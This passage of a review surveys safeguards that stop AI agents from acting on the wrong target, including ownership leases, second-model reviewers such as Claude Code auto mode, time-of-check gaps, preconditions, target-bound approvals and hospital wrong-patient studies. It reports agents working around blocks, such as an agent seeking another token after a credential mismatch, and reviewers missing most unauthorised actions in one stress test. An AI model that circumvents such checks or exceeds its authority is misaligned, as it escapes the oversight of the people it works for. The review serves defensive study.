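A separate payment task comes closer to testing whether the target is verified. The user authorises an invoice, the agent reads ledger entries and a note, and PROVISO chooses between two transfers. A transfer is correct only if the recipient, amount, subject and date are all correct. In a quarter of the 4,096 cases, the documents conflict with the authorisation. PROVISO made the correct transfer in 88.5% of cases and an unsafe one in under 0.4%. It apparently made no transfer in the other 11%, so its caution left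 those invoices unpaid. The paper doesn't report how many of the unsafe transfers went to the wrong recipient.

It is also unclear how much PROVISO relies on the distinction between the contract and external material. In the test of 707 calls, another model summarised both after reading the tools' output, so its summary of what the user authorised could contain the same error as the documents. In a different test, on detecting malicious add-ons, removing the labels that mark each text's role lowered the score by only half a point, which could be chance. Yan and colleagues also train a separate version for each benchmark, so the low error rates may not carry over to a new setting.

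A model that writes the contract from the user's request can get it wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews a benchmark in which models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language, and only 24.8 to 34.2% of the translations had the right meaning. A list of permitted servers is much simpler than a formal plan, so the error rate should be lower, but a user would still do well to check the list.

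### Ownership checks

Another approach is to record which task is already using each resource. *LeaseGuard* (Zhu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this with *leases*, which are temporary records of ownership. Each lease specifies a resource (such as a file, a network port or a share of memory), the task that depends on it, a way to check that the task is still running properly, and an expiry date.

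Before an agent's action runs, LeaseGuard resolves alternative names for the target resource to one standard identifier and checks for a lease on it. If another healthy task holds the resource, LeaseGuard blocks any action that would destroy it, unless the agent has a one-time permission for that operation on that resource. Where possible, it offers an alternative, such as a different port.

The researchers wrote 60 scenarios in which a new task conflicts with an existing one, and ran each with two small models.

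| Safeguard | Displaced the existing task | Completed the new task |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt to preserve existing tasks | 73.3% | 95.0% |
| LeaseGuard | 0% | 91.7% |
| Ban on destructive operations | 0% | 6.7–15.0%, depending on the model |

The ban protected existing tasks but stopped nearly all the work, because it refused the operation for every target. In matched scenarios without a conflict, agents using LeaseGuard completed 98.3% of tasks, which suggests that LeaseGuard rarely stopped a task by mistake. The 0% rate comes from 120 runs, so the true rate could still be around 3%. The lookup took less than 0.1 milliseconds on average.

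Of the methods with published tests, this one comes closest to preventing wrong-target errors, because the check depends on the object as well as the operation. But the scenarios test conflicts over a resource, not cases where an agent mistakes one resource for another. The agents also chose from a short list of operations and resources, and those choices are much easier to check than free-form shell commands.

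A lease shows who depends on an object, but not which object the user meant. If the agent's task holds leases on two databases, LeaseGuard will let it delete either. If a test service is using the staging database, LeaseGuard will block a deletion the user wants until somebody grants the one-time permission. Blocking it may be worthwhile, because the permission must specify the exact resource, which supplies the second input the check needs.

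Zhu and colleagues also found that an agent could delete another task's resource by giving that task's name, because an early version of the check relied on the task name in the request. They fixed this by also verifying the identity behind the request. A second problem they found remains unfixed. If a healthy task fails to renew its lease in time, LeaseGuard treats its resource as free. Commands sent straight to the shell also bypass the check.

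### Predicting harm from the state of a network

In network repair, whether a command helps or harms can depend entirely on the current state of the network. Labarta, Pahde and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Signals to Verify NetOps Agents with Action-Level Granularity*, studied ten models that repaired faults in a small simulated network with one router and six hosts. They built a second, symbolic model of the network and used it to count the broken parts before and after each command. If *d* is that count, the value of an action is:

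*a* = *d*(before) − *d*(after) − 1

A command that repairs one part scores 0, one that changes nothing scores −1, and one that breaks a working part scores −2 or less. Scoring each action by its effect can reveal a harmful step even in a run that eventually succeeds.

The researchers then tried to predict harm before the command ran. Their best predictor used how much each attention head inside the model (a component that selects which earlier text to use) contributed to the answer. They compared it with a simpler predictor that used the command, the visible network state and the model's confidence.

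The simpler predictor missed 15.5% of the commands that were followed by harm within three turns, and the internal one missed 9.5%. Both also flagged 51% of harmless commands, and only 32% of the flags were correct. Some of the harm came from the agent's later commands. When only harm from the proposed command was counted, the internal predictor's advantage was much smaller.

Harm in this test would include a change to the wrong interface or subnet, but the study doesn't count such changes separately. The comparison also puts the simpler predictor at a disadvantage in detecting them. The researchers replaced addresses, interfaces and machine names with placeholders to stop it memorising commands, so it couldn't tell a change to one subnet from the same change to another.

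The symbolic model may be the more useful result for checking targets. It reproduced the simulated network's connections exactly in 98.2% of turns, and an operator with a model that accurate could test a command on it before running the command for real. Such a model would be harder to build for real networks, which have backup routes and far more equipment.

### Review by a second model

A second language model can read a proposed command and judge whether the user authorised it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a two-stage reviewer of this kind. A fast first stage answers yes or no and leans towards blocking. If it flags the command, a slower second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.

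The first stage alone blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of those that went beyond what the user wanted. With both stages, false blocks fell to 0.4%, but misses rose to 17%. The 17% figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as authorising the action.

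Other tests of auto mode give very different results. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test with 1,053 planted, clearly dangerous commands. besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises a stress test that placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other.

| Test | What auto mode had to stop | Miss rate | False-block rate |
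|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, staff sessions | Actions beyond the user's intent | 17% | 0.4% |
| Anthropic, planted commands | Clearly dangerous commands | 11% | Not reported |
| Wu and colleagues | Harm hidden inside a project tool | 62.7% of tasks ended in harm | 3.9% |
| Stress test in besthub.dev | Actions on neighbouring, unauthorised targets | 81.0% | 19.8% |

Auto mode did worst on the stress test, which is the most relevant to wrong targets. It let through 115 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. One reason is that Claude Code allows file edits inside the project folder without review, so an agent that edits the production settings file instead of the staging one could pass unchecked. But even among the types of action that do go to the reviewer, the reviewer missed 70.3% of those that exceeded the agent's authority. The test used an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.6,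 and its tasks were designed to be difficult, so everyday miss rates should be lower.

The reviewer can catch some wrong targets from the conversation alone. In one case from Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, because the user never identified that job and it could belong to someone else.

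The reviewer is much less likely to catch an error in the connection. It sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that the agent can't persuade the reviewer to approve a command, and the results because they may contain planted instructions. In the `staging.env` example, the reviewer would see a request to delete "orders" in staging, followed by `dropdb orders`, and the two appear to match. Even if the agent had queried the server and received the production address, the reviewer wouldn't see that result.

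Giving the reviewer the full transcript wouldn't necessarily help, because the file name and confidently worded plan that misled the agent would probably mislead the reviewer too. In Anthropic's tests, adding the agent's messages and the command results made the reviewer worse at catching unwanted actions. A different model might flag an assumption that the agent accepted, but it can't work out a server address that isn't in its input.

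Independent evidence about the target makes more difference. In tests by Wu and colleagues, a reviewer that saw the whole conversation but no report of the command's effects allowed harm in 17.6% of dangerous tasks and blocked 61.8% of the matching safe tasks. A reviewer that saw only the command and the report allowed harm in 1.0% of dangerous tasks and blocked none of the safe ones. The reviewer in Anthropic's auto mode now receives the repository's current status before a command that could discard uncommitted work, and it checks whether the destination of a Git upload is public, private or trusted. A harness could do the same for databases by running the identity query itself and giving the reviewer the result.

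The user's messages remain a weak point, because the reviewer treats them as authorisation. *Ajar* (2026) tested auto mode on a banking task in which an agent had to update a rent payment. Auto mode allowed the correct update and refused both wrong variants the agent proposed. But when the user's message included the instruction to make a call, auto mode allowed every call the researchers tried. A user who pastes the wrong server address into a request could therefore authorise the mistake.

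### What the agent does after a refusal

Blocking a command doesn't ensure that the agent finishes the job safely. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that carry out transactions, in which a checker blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe ways to proceed. Nobody has yet replicated this study, but the PocketOS agent behaved similarly when a credential mismatch stopped its original task and it looked for another token.

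Claude Code's auto mode tells the agent why each command was blocked and instructs it not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval. When the target is wrong, the most useful reason to give is that the command would reach prod-db.example but the task authorises only staging-db.example, because the agent can then correct its connection.

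## Keeping the target the same between the check and the action

An agent can check its target correctly and still act on a different one if something changes in between:

1. An agent queries the cluster in the current Kubernetes context and confirms that it is staging.
2. In another terminal window, an engineer switches the shared context to production.
3. The agent deletes the payments service, and the command goes to production.

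The answer in step 1 was correct when the agent received it. The interval between steps 1 and 3 is the *time-of-check gap*, which security researchers call "time of check to time of use", or TOCTOU. Surgical teams keep this gap short by holding the time-out immediately before the incision.

There has been little research on the gap between the check and the action in agents. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found only two mainly about it.

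### How the gap opens

A conventional script may leave only milliseconds between a check and a deletion. An agent takes longer because the model has to read the result of the check and generate the next command. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) measured an average of 1.7 seconds between two such steps in one set of tasks.

The agent can also cause the change itself. It might run `realpath -e ./build` and confirm that the folder belongs to an old copy of a project, then move to the live project to read a file. If it then runs `rm -r ./build`, it deletes the live project's build folder. Environment variables cause a similar problem in harnesses that start a new shell for each command. An agent may set `PGHOST` to the staging server and verify the connection in one command, but the next command runs without that setting and uses the default server. Writing the full path or server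 name in the destructive command prevents both mistakes.

Waiting for a person's approval can extend the gap to hours. Peng and Wu (2026), in *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, call a decision a *stale approval* if it was right when requested but wrong by the time it takes effect. In their example, a team has spent 9 of its 10 daily credits, and an agent asks for approval to spend one more. While the reviewer is deciding, another agent spends the last credit. If the system acts on the approval without rechecking the budget, the team goes over its limit. Similarly, a table that was unused in the morning may be in use when a manager approves its deletion in the afternoon.

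### What tests have found

Lilienthal and Hong released the first benchmark for this problem, TOCTOU-Bench, in August 2025. It has 66 office tasks, such as sending messages and managing a calendar, that take at least two steps. The researchers judged that 56 of them contained a possible gap, where the agent reads something and later acts as if it had not changed. They tested three countermeasures with OpenAI's GPT-4o:

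- Rewriting the user's request to discourage separate checks and actions lowered the number of plans with a gap from 55 to 53.
- An automatic monitor looked for risky pairs of steps. It found 25% of the gaps in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans.
- Combining two steps into a single tool cut the average delay from 1.70 to 0.07 seconds.

With all three in place, the share of completed runs with a gap fell from 12% to 8%, or from about eight tasks to five. It is unclear why the starting figure is only 12% when 55 of the 66 plans had a gap. The 12% may count only the gaps that the monitor detected, since 14% of 55 is also about eight. The benchmark counts opportunities for error, so neither figure measures how often an agent acted on the wrong target.

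In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) later tested ten open-source web-browsing agents by changing the target while the agents were running. They used nine purpose-built pages and five real websites, and all ten agents failed on at least one kind of change. In one case, a subscription pop-up appeared over an article link after the agent had chosen where to click, so the click landed on the pop-up.

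The outcome depended on how the agent identified its target. Agents that clicked at a screen position hit whatever had moved there, much as edits by line number landed on the wrong lines in Althoubi's test. Agents that referred to the page element itself usually reached the right one, or got an error if that element had disappeared. But an element reference doesn't help when the button stays the same and the price beside it rises above the user's limit.

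Agents can't be relied on to notice such changes. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, gave five models tasks in which an approval, or a fact behind it, changed partway through. The instructions allowed the agent to make the change only while both still held. The table shows, for two of the models, how many of 36 runs ended with an unauthorised change.

| What the agent received | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
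|---|---|---|
| No signal | 25 | 30 |
| A tool for checking the current status | 2 | 22 |
| A notice of the change | 1 | 0 |

The agents could not have detected some of the changes in the first row with the tools they had. The difference in the second row comes mainly from how often the models used the status tool. GPT queried it after the change in 34 runs and Sonnet in 12. The harness therefore needs to repeat the check itself instead of leaving it to the model.

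### Making the check part of the change

Repeating the check just before the action shortens the gap between them but doesn't close it. A *precondition* is a stronger remedy because the receiving system tests it as part of making the change.

*Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on a PostgreSQL database, using 16 operations such as restarting a job or deleting a file. A second program changed the data at the worst possible moment. 45.5% of the writes were unsafe without any check, and the same share were unsafe with a separate check before the write, because the data changed after the check. With the condition inside the write, none of the 3,520 attempts was unsafe.

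The separate check did much better when the changes came at random times. Without it, unsafe writes reached 66% in one busy setting, but they never exceeded 0.2% with the check. So a last-moment check is well worth running where a system doesn't support preconditions.

Many web services accept a precondition in the request. When the harness reads a record, the server returns a version tag with it, and the harness sends the tag back with the deletion:

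```
DELETE /databases/orders HTTP/1.1
Host: api.example
If-Match: "v17"
```

If the record is at version 18 by then, the server returns the error "412 Precondition Failed" and deletes nothing. Some services ignore the `If-Match` line and delete the record anyway, so a developer should first test the service by sending a delete request with a wrong tag for a disposable record.

Kubernetes lets the request specify the object's system-generated ID as well as its name:

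```
DELETE /api/v1/namespaces/payments/pods/worker-3

{"apiVersion": "v1", "kind": "DeleteOptions",
 "preconditions": {"uid": "0c8e6f1a-52b7-4d19-9a3e-6b1f0d7c2e44"}}
```

According to Kubernetes' *delete options*, the server returns "409 Conflict" if the precondition doesn't hold. In a copy of the source code hosted by NetApp, the error message suggests that someone may have deleted the object and created another under the same name. Checking the ID also protects against a switched context, because `worker-3` in production would normally have a different ID from `worker-3` in staging.

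In PostgreSQL, a harness can put the check and the deletion in one transaction, a group of commands that either all take effect or all fail. This one deletes a table called `import_2024`, but only from the staging server:

```
BEGIN;
DO $$
BEGIN
  IF host(inet_server_addr()) IS DISTINCT FROM '10.0.4.12'
     OR (SELECT environment FROM public.target_marker)
        IS DISTINCT FROM 'staging' THEN
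    RAISE EXCEPTION 'wrong server';
  END IF;
  LOCK TABLE public.import_2024 IN ACCESS EXCLUSIVE MODE;
  IF 'public.import_2024'::regclass::oid <> 48213 THEN
    RAISE EXCEPTION 'table has been replaced';
  END IF;
END $$;
DROP TABLE public.import_2024;
COMMIT;
```

The first test compares the server's address and environment marker with the expected values. The lock then stops anyone else from using or replacing the table, and the second test compares the table's internal number with the one the harness recorded earlier. If either test fails, PostgreSQL cancels the whole transaction, including the `DROP TABLE`. All the commands have to run in one session, because if each used a separate connection, the target could change between the checks and the `DROP TABLE`.

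### Choosing the condition

A precondition protects only against the changes it covers. The simplest kind requires the record's version to be unchanged. In tests by Zheng and colleagues, this condition prevented every unsafe write in the main set but also blocked 80% of the cases where the change was harmless, such as a new entry in an audit field. A condition that listed only the relevant facts, such as "this job has failed", blocked none of the harmless cases.

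The narrower condition, however, relies on someone thinking of every relevant fact. The researchers tried five hazards that their conditions didn't mention, and the conditions caught none of them. In one, a new job began to refer to an unused file after an agent had checked it but before the agent deleted it. Searching for such references as part of the deletion worked if the job had already saved its reference, but failed in all 100 trials where the job was saving it at the same moment. The deletion became safe only when the agent and the job both had to take the same lock first.

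The harness should also record the expected version or ID itself. When Zheng and colleagues used the version number that the model wrote in its request, 4.9% of attempts led to an unsafe write. The models sometimes wrote a different number from the one they had read, and it happened to match the new version. There were no unsafe writes when the researchers used the number recorded by the harness. All the models tested in this comparison were small, and some copied the number almost perfectly.

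A refusal works better if it includes the reason. Small models that were told only that the version had changed, and then read a possibly outdated copy of the record, retried the unsafe action after 48.2% of refusals. When the refusal included the failed condition and the current value, they retried it after 1.6%.

### Three levels of protection

He and Yu (2026), in *KedgeFlow*, propose a gateway that holds the credentials for a system and carries out only approved changes. Their design, from October 2026, grades each action by when the check takes place:

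| Level | When the check takes place | Example | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | In the same step as the change | A Kubernetes deletion that specifies the object's ID | The condition may omit something important |
| B | Just before the gateway sends the request | An identity query followed by the deletion of a whole PostgreSQL database | The target can change after the check |
| C | After the system accepts the request | A deletion through a service that offers only a status report | The damage may already be done |

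He and Yu assign levels to actions, not products. PostgreSQL can reach Level A when an agent deletes a table, but it doesn't let an agent delete a whole database inside a transaction. The harness can still run the identity query and the deletion in one session, so both reach the same server, but someone could replace the database between the two steps.

Level A also requires every program that can change the target to follow the same rule. He and Yu tested their gateway only on a simulated target. The gateway rejected altered requests, and when 32 copies of one approved request arrived together, it carried out only one. These tests show that the design can work, but not how reliably it would protect a real cloud service.

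### Approvals tied to one target

An approval can fail even if nothing changes while the agent waits, because it may not specify what the person approved. *Guarded Commits* (2026) gives the example of a log entry that records Alice's approval but not which version of the work she saw.

Santos-Grueiro collected 17 security flaws, since fixed, in which three agent products carried out something that the approval didn't cover. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of a script or the folder a symbolic link led to. In the other 12, the approval was too loose from the start. One product let an agent that had approval to run a command on one machine run it on another.

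The remedy is to tie the approval to the exact request. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "delete record rec-123 because it is a duplicate". The system turns this request into a short-lived certificate that lets the agent delete rec-123 and no other record.

As a second safeguard, once the system has worked out the effect of the deletion, it computes a hash of the tool, the request and the expected effect. The later request must produce the same hash. Switching to rec-124 at this stage would change the hash and invalidate the approval.

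Someone might instead edit rec-123 while the approval is pending, perhaps because it turns out not to be a duplicate. The agent's request hasn't changed, so the hash may still match. *OpenPort Protocol* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which describes the underlying system, therefore adds an optional "state witness", a second hash based on the record's current version. The server recomputes this hash just before the deletion and refuses if the record has changed. Without this option, the approval fixes which record the agent may delete but doesn't guarantee that the record is unchanged since the person reviewed it.

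The certificate can also be wrong, because the system has to interpret the user's request. In 306 trials with real models, Zhu and Wang saw no unsafe action completed. But in 9 to 27% of the cases where the system should have rejected a request, depending on the model, it accepted the request as a draft for a person to review.

An approval should specify the environment too. *Loop Engineering* (2026) proposes a single-use receipt that records the person, action, target and version, so permission for a test system doesn't extend to production. *Beyond Approved Actions* (2026) applies a similar rule to payments, where approval to pay an invoice is no longer valid if the company then blocks the supplier.

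Terraform's saved plans offer some of this protection. The command `terraform plan -destroy -out=cleanup.tfplan` saves a list of deletions to a file, and `terraform apply cleanup.tfplan` carries out those deletions without making a new list. A person can therefore approve the same list that Terraform will use. If the state file has changed since the plan was saved, Terraform rejects the plan as stale. At DataTalks.Club, Terraform should have rejected any plan saved before the agent replaced the state file.

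However, Terraform compares only the state file. If a colleague loads customer data into a database on the list, the state file stays the same and Terraform still applies the plan. Terraform also rereads any credentials in environment variables when it applies the plan, so the harness should repeat the identity query then.

### A worked example

A user asks an agent to drop `import_2024`, an unused table in the staging database. The agent can't edit the company's list of environments, which gives staging's address as 10.0.4.12 and its marker as "staging". Production is at 10.0.8.20 and also has a table named `import_2024`.

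The harness goes through six steps:

1. **Stated target.** It takes the table and environment from the user's request and looks up staging's address and marker in the company's list.
2. **Identity query.** It asks the server for its address and marker, using the connection that will carry the deletion.
3. **Affected objects.** It lists the table's internal number, row count and indexes, along with any views or other tables that depend on it. PostgreSQL's usage statistics show whether anything has read the table recently.
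4. **Comparison.** It compares the results of steps 2 and 3 with the request and the company's list, and stops if anything differs.
5. **Conditional change.** It runs the transaction shown earlier. `DROP TABLE` adds a check of its own, because by default it refuses to delete a table that a view or another table's foreign key depends on.
6. **Check afterwards.** It opens new connections to the listed addresses, so as not to repeat any mistake about the server, and confirms that the table has gone from staging and is still in production.

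If the connection breaks during step 5, the harness can't determine whether the deletion took effect, so it should go to step 6 instead of running the transaction again.

Now suppose that someone has pasted the production address into `staging.env`. The user's request and the agent's command are the same as before.

| Step | Correct connection | Production connection |
|---|---|---|
| Stated target | `import_2024` at 10.0.4.12, "staging" | The same |
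| Identity query | 10.0.4.12, "staging" | 10.0.8.20, "production" |
| Affected objects | 1,200 rows, no recent reads | 3 million rows, read today |
| Comparison | Match | **Mismatch, so the harness stops** |
| Conditional change | Table deleted | Not run |
| Check afterwards | Gone from staging, present in production | Present in both |

The comparison in step 4 stops the deletion because the server's address and marker don't match the company's entry for staging. The row count and recent reads are further warnings, though they might look normal if the production table were small and rarely used.

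If the connection is correct in step 4 but the agent reloads `staging.env` before step 5, the comparison has already passed and can't catch the error. The transaction then runs on the production server, finds the wrong address and marker, and aborts before it locks or deletes the table.

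## Asking a person to confirm the target

In the worked example, the harness stopped because the server's address didn't match the company's list. If the list has no entry for the server, or the user's request fits several objects, the harness has to ask a person. Many harnesses also ask before any risky command.

How much protection a confirmation gives depends on what the person has to do. They might press "yes", read a summary, type the resource's name, look up an identifier somewhere else, or get a second person to agree. The best measurements of such designs come from hospitals, where doctors order drugs and tests on a computer and sometimes enter an order in the wrong patient's record. The system accepts the order, much as a database server accepts a deletion meant for another server.

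### Orders for the wrong patient

Hospitals used to learn of these errors mainly when staff reported them. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, voluntary reports suggested that the average hospital had nine a year. Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, instead searched the ordering system's records for a pattern they called *retract-and-reorder*:

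1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the order for a different patient.

Researchers phoned the clinicians soon afterwards and confirmed that 170 of 223 such events (76.2%) were wrong-patient orders. Using this measure, they estimated that clinicians at four hospitals placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009, or 58 per 100,000 orders, and that one in six clinicians made the mistake.

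The team then ran a randomised trial with 4,028 clinicians in three groups. The first group had no extra check. In the second, the order screen opened with the patient's name, gender and age, which the clinician could dismiss with one click. In the third, the order screen stayed locked until the clinician typed the patient's initials, gender and age.

Across 901,776 ordering sessions, the click lowered the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2 to 28%), and retyping lowered them by 40% (29 to 50%). The two intervals don't overlap, so the difference between the designs is unlikely to be due to chance.

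These percentages probably understate how much retyping reduced wrong-patient orders. About a quarter of the flagged events were not wrong-patient orders, and there is no obvious reason an identity check would prevent those. If their number stayed the same, retyping prevented slightly more than half of the actual wrong-patient orders.

A more serious limitation is that the measure detects only mistakes that clinicians noticed and corrected themselves. *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors* (Spector, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes these events as near misses, caught before they reached the patient. A wrong order that nobody noticed looks like any other order in the records. The trial therefore can't show whether retyping also prevents 40% of the errors that would have gone unnoticed, which are the most likely to harm patients.

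Retyping may work better because a person can click without reading, but has to think of the patient, or at least look at the details, to type them. This matters because wrong-patient orders usually result from a lapse of attention. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023), a review of 15 papers, cites one study that attributes over 80% of these orders to interruptions and only 10% to picking the wrong item from a list. Typically, a doctor opens a second record to answer a colleague's question, then continues in it by mistake. A developer who supervises several agents in several windows works in much the same way.

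### Delays, photographs and open records

Later studies used the same measure to test other designs. *Intercepting wrong-patient orders in a computerized provider order entry system* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a confirmation box added to the ordering system of five emergency departments. Clinicians could not dismiss the box for 2.5 seconds. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (2016) describes a hospital in the Bronx that asked clinicians for the patient's initials and year of birth. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) studied photographs shown at the top of the record in a Boston emergency department.

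Two other designs changed working conditions without asking for confirmation. Adelman's group gave newborns more distinctive temporary names, so that "Babygirl Jackson" became "Wendysgirl Jackson", using her mother's first name. *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records* (2019) reports a trial that randomly assigned 3,356 clinicians to have either one patient record open at a time or up to four.

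| Design | Kind of study | Wrong-patient events | Time cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | Randomised | 16% lower odds | Not reported |
| Retype initials, gender and age | Randomised | 40% lower odds | 6.6 seconds a session |
| Confirm after a 2.5-second delay | Before and after, with a control group | 30% fewer | 4.2 seconds a prompt |
| Retype initials and birth year | Before and after | 35% fewer | 6.2 seconds, falling to 4.0 with practice |
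| Photograph in the record | Comparison without randomisation | 43% lower odds | None for the person ordering |
| Distinctive newborn names | Before and after | 36% lower odds | None for the person ordering |
| One open record instead of up to four | Randomised | No significant difference | Not reported |

After two years, the delay had kept most of its effect. Wrong-patient orders were still 24.8% below the original rate, even though clinicians saw the box at the start of every ordering session. But errors were so rare that preventing one took 1.5 hours of doctors' time, or nearly 1,300 prompts at 4.2 seconds each. NEJM Journal Watch reports this time as an average of 2.1 minutes per shift, which sounds much more acceptable.

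The Bronx results are less certain because they come from eight weeks in one department, with only about 32 events after the change. The photograph study covered far more, 2.6 million orders, but staff photographed fewer of the most seriously ill patients, who also had fewer wrong-patient orders. The reduction was 28% before adjusting for severity and other factors, and 43% after. *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events* (Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues, 2024) found a similar reduction of 40% at a children's hospital system. People can't learn to dismiss a photograph because it needs no click.

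In the trial, limiting clinicians to one open record, as American safety guidance recommended, did not detectably reduce wrong-patient orders. These occurred in 90.7 of every 100,000 sessions with the limit and 88.0 without it, and the confidence interval rules out a benefit of more than about 10%. Clinicians who were allowed four open records still completed two-thirds of their sessions with only one open, so the trial doesn't prove that having several open is harmless.

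The limit also led some clinicians to borrow a colleague's login or give orders verbally, according to Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026) in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*. The updated guidance drops the limit and recommends photographs more strongly.

### What each design can catch

Suppose an agent is about to run `dropdb orders`. The user means the staging database, but the agent is connected to production. Only some of the five kinds of confirmation could reveal the mistake.

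| What the person does | Could it reveal the wrong server? | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Presses "yes" | Only if the prompt includes the server and the person reads it | The person clicks out of habit |
| Reads a summary | Yes, if it includes the server's own answer | The summary repeats the agent's assumption |
| Types the resource's name | No, because both databases are called "orders" | The person copies the name from the prompt |
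| Supplies an identifier from another source | Yes | The person copies it from the same screen |
| Gets a second person's approval | Only if that person checks separate evidence | Each person relies on the other |

Many online services make users type a resource's name before deleting it. Someone who has clicked on the wrong item in a list may notice the unfamiliar name as they type it. Typing the name doesn't help if they are in the wrong environment and the resource there has the same name as the one they meant to delete.

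Typing identifiers can also fail as a check when the person can copy them from the open record. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* notes that the box in the Bronx hospital covered about three-quarters of the screen and left the open record's header visible behind it. A doctor in the wrong record could pass the check by copying the initials and birth year from that header.

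A better prompt requires the user to enter information it doesn't display. Before running `dropdb orders`, the harness could ask the user to enter the staging server's address from the work ticket or the company's server list, then compare it with the address the connected server returns. This would reveal a mistaken connection to production even if the user hadn't suspected one. If the prompt displayed the connected server's address, a hurried user could copy it, and the check would pass even on production.

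Hospitals have had this problem with barcodes too. A nurse is supposed to scan the patient's wristband at the bedside, but the system will also accept a scan of a copy kept elsewhere. Weatherford and colleagues still recommend barcodes or a similar system, partly because in one analysis, facilities that used electronic identification had less than a third as many mislabelled blood samples as those that relied on manual checks.

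There is less evidence on asking a second person. In one study that Garrod and colleagues reviewed, pharmacists cancelled nearly half of the medication ordering errors the researchers identified, so a second reader can catch many mistakes. Nurses often noticed a mistake because the order didn't fit the patient's condition, information that isn't in the order itself. But one clinician admitted relying on the pharmacist to catch errors in hurried orders.

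A second approval adds much less protection than it appears to if both reviewers read the same prompt. If each reviewer independently misses 30% of wrong targets, both will miss only 9%. But if both see "staging" in the prompt and look no further, they will tend to miss the same errors, and the combined rate will stay close to 30%. At Atlassian, the engineers who reviewed the deletion script all checked the code but not the identifiers, so another reviewer who did the same might have changed nothing. The second reviewer should get the intended target from the original request and query the actual target separately.

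### Approval fatigue and the 93% figure

People respond less and less to a signal that keeps appearing without consequence, which psychologists call *habituation*. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research on security prompts. Few users paid attention to the permission screens shown during software installation, and few understood them. People also tended to accept consent boxes that looked like familiar boilerplate. How well warnings worked depended strongly on their design, which fits the lasting effect of the 2.5-second delay.

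Anthropic calls the same tendency in people who supervise agents *approval fatigue*, and reports that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. In an August 2026 article, it gives the figure as 97% and suggests that many users click through by reflex.

People may approve requests without checking them, but a high approval rate alone can't establish that. If 97 of 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly attentive reviewer will approve 97%, but so will one who rejects three at random and probably lets through all the dangerous ones. Researchers have to know which requests were dangerous to tell these reviewers apart.

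Anthropic also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. This shows that users are willing to refuse. But a plan gives them far more to disagree with than a request to run tests, so even careful users would reject plans more often.

The steps people take to avoid prompts are stronger evidence of fatigue. According to Anthropic, 62% of users have turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 cases, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the prompt showed the command but not its effect on the files. For example, `python3 setup.py` looks routine,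 but approving it lets whatever code is in the script run.

### How well people catch an agent's mistakes

Anthropic tested how closely people read permission prompts by having 1,053 paid testers work on coding tasks in a prepared environment. Partway through each session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

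Developers might do better on their own systems, because the testers weren't risking a real project. The drop after 50 prompts may have causes besides fatigue, since the testers who got that far could include those who clicked fastest. But the test commands were meant to look dangerous, and a command sent to the wrong server often doesn't look dangerous, so it should be harder to catch.

Anthropic published the result to support making its automatic reviewer the default. The reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands, though it did much worse in the harder tests described earlier. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production.

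Hossain and colleagues tested whether a better prompt helps. They asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of which broke a restriction set by the user. In one scenario, a user allows an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor `report.csv`, which it built from the full invoice data. The user has permitted the recipient and the action, but not the contents.

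Each volunteer used one of four kinds of prompt:

| Contents of the prompt | Bad requests approved | Good requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence spelled out | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

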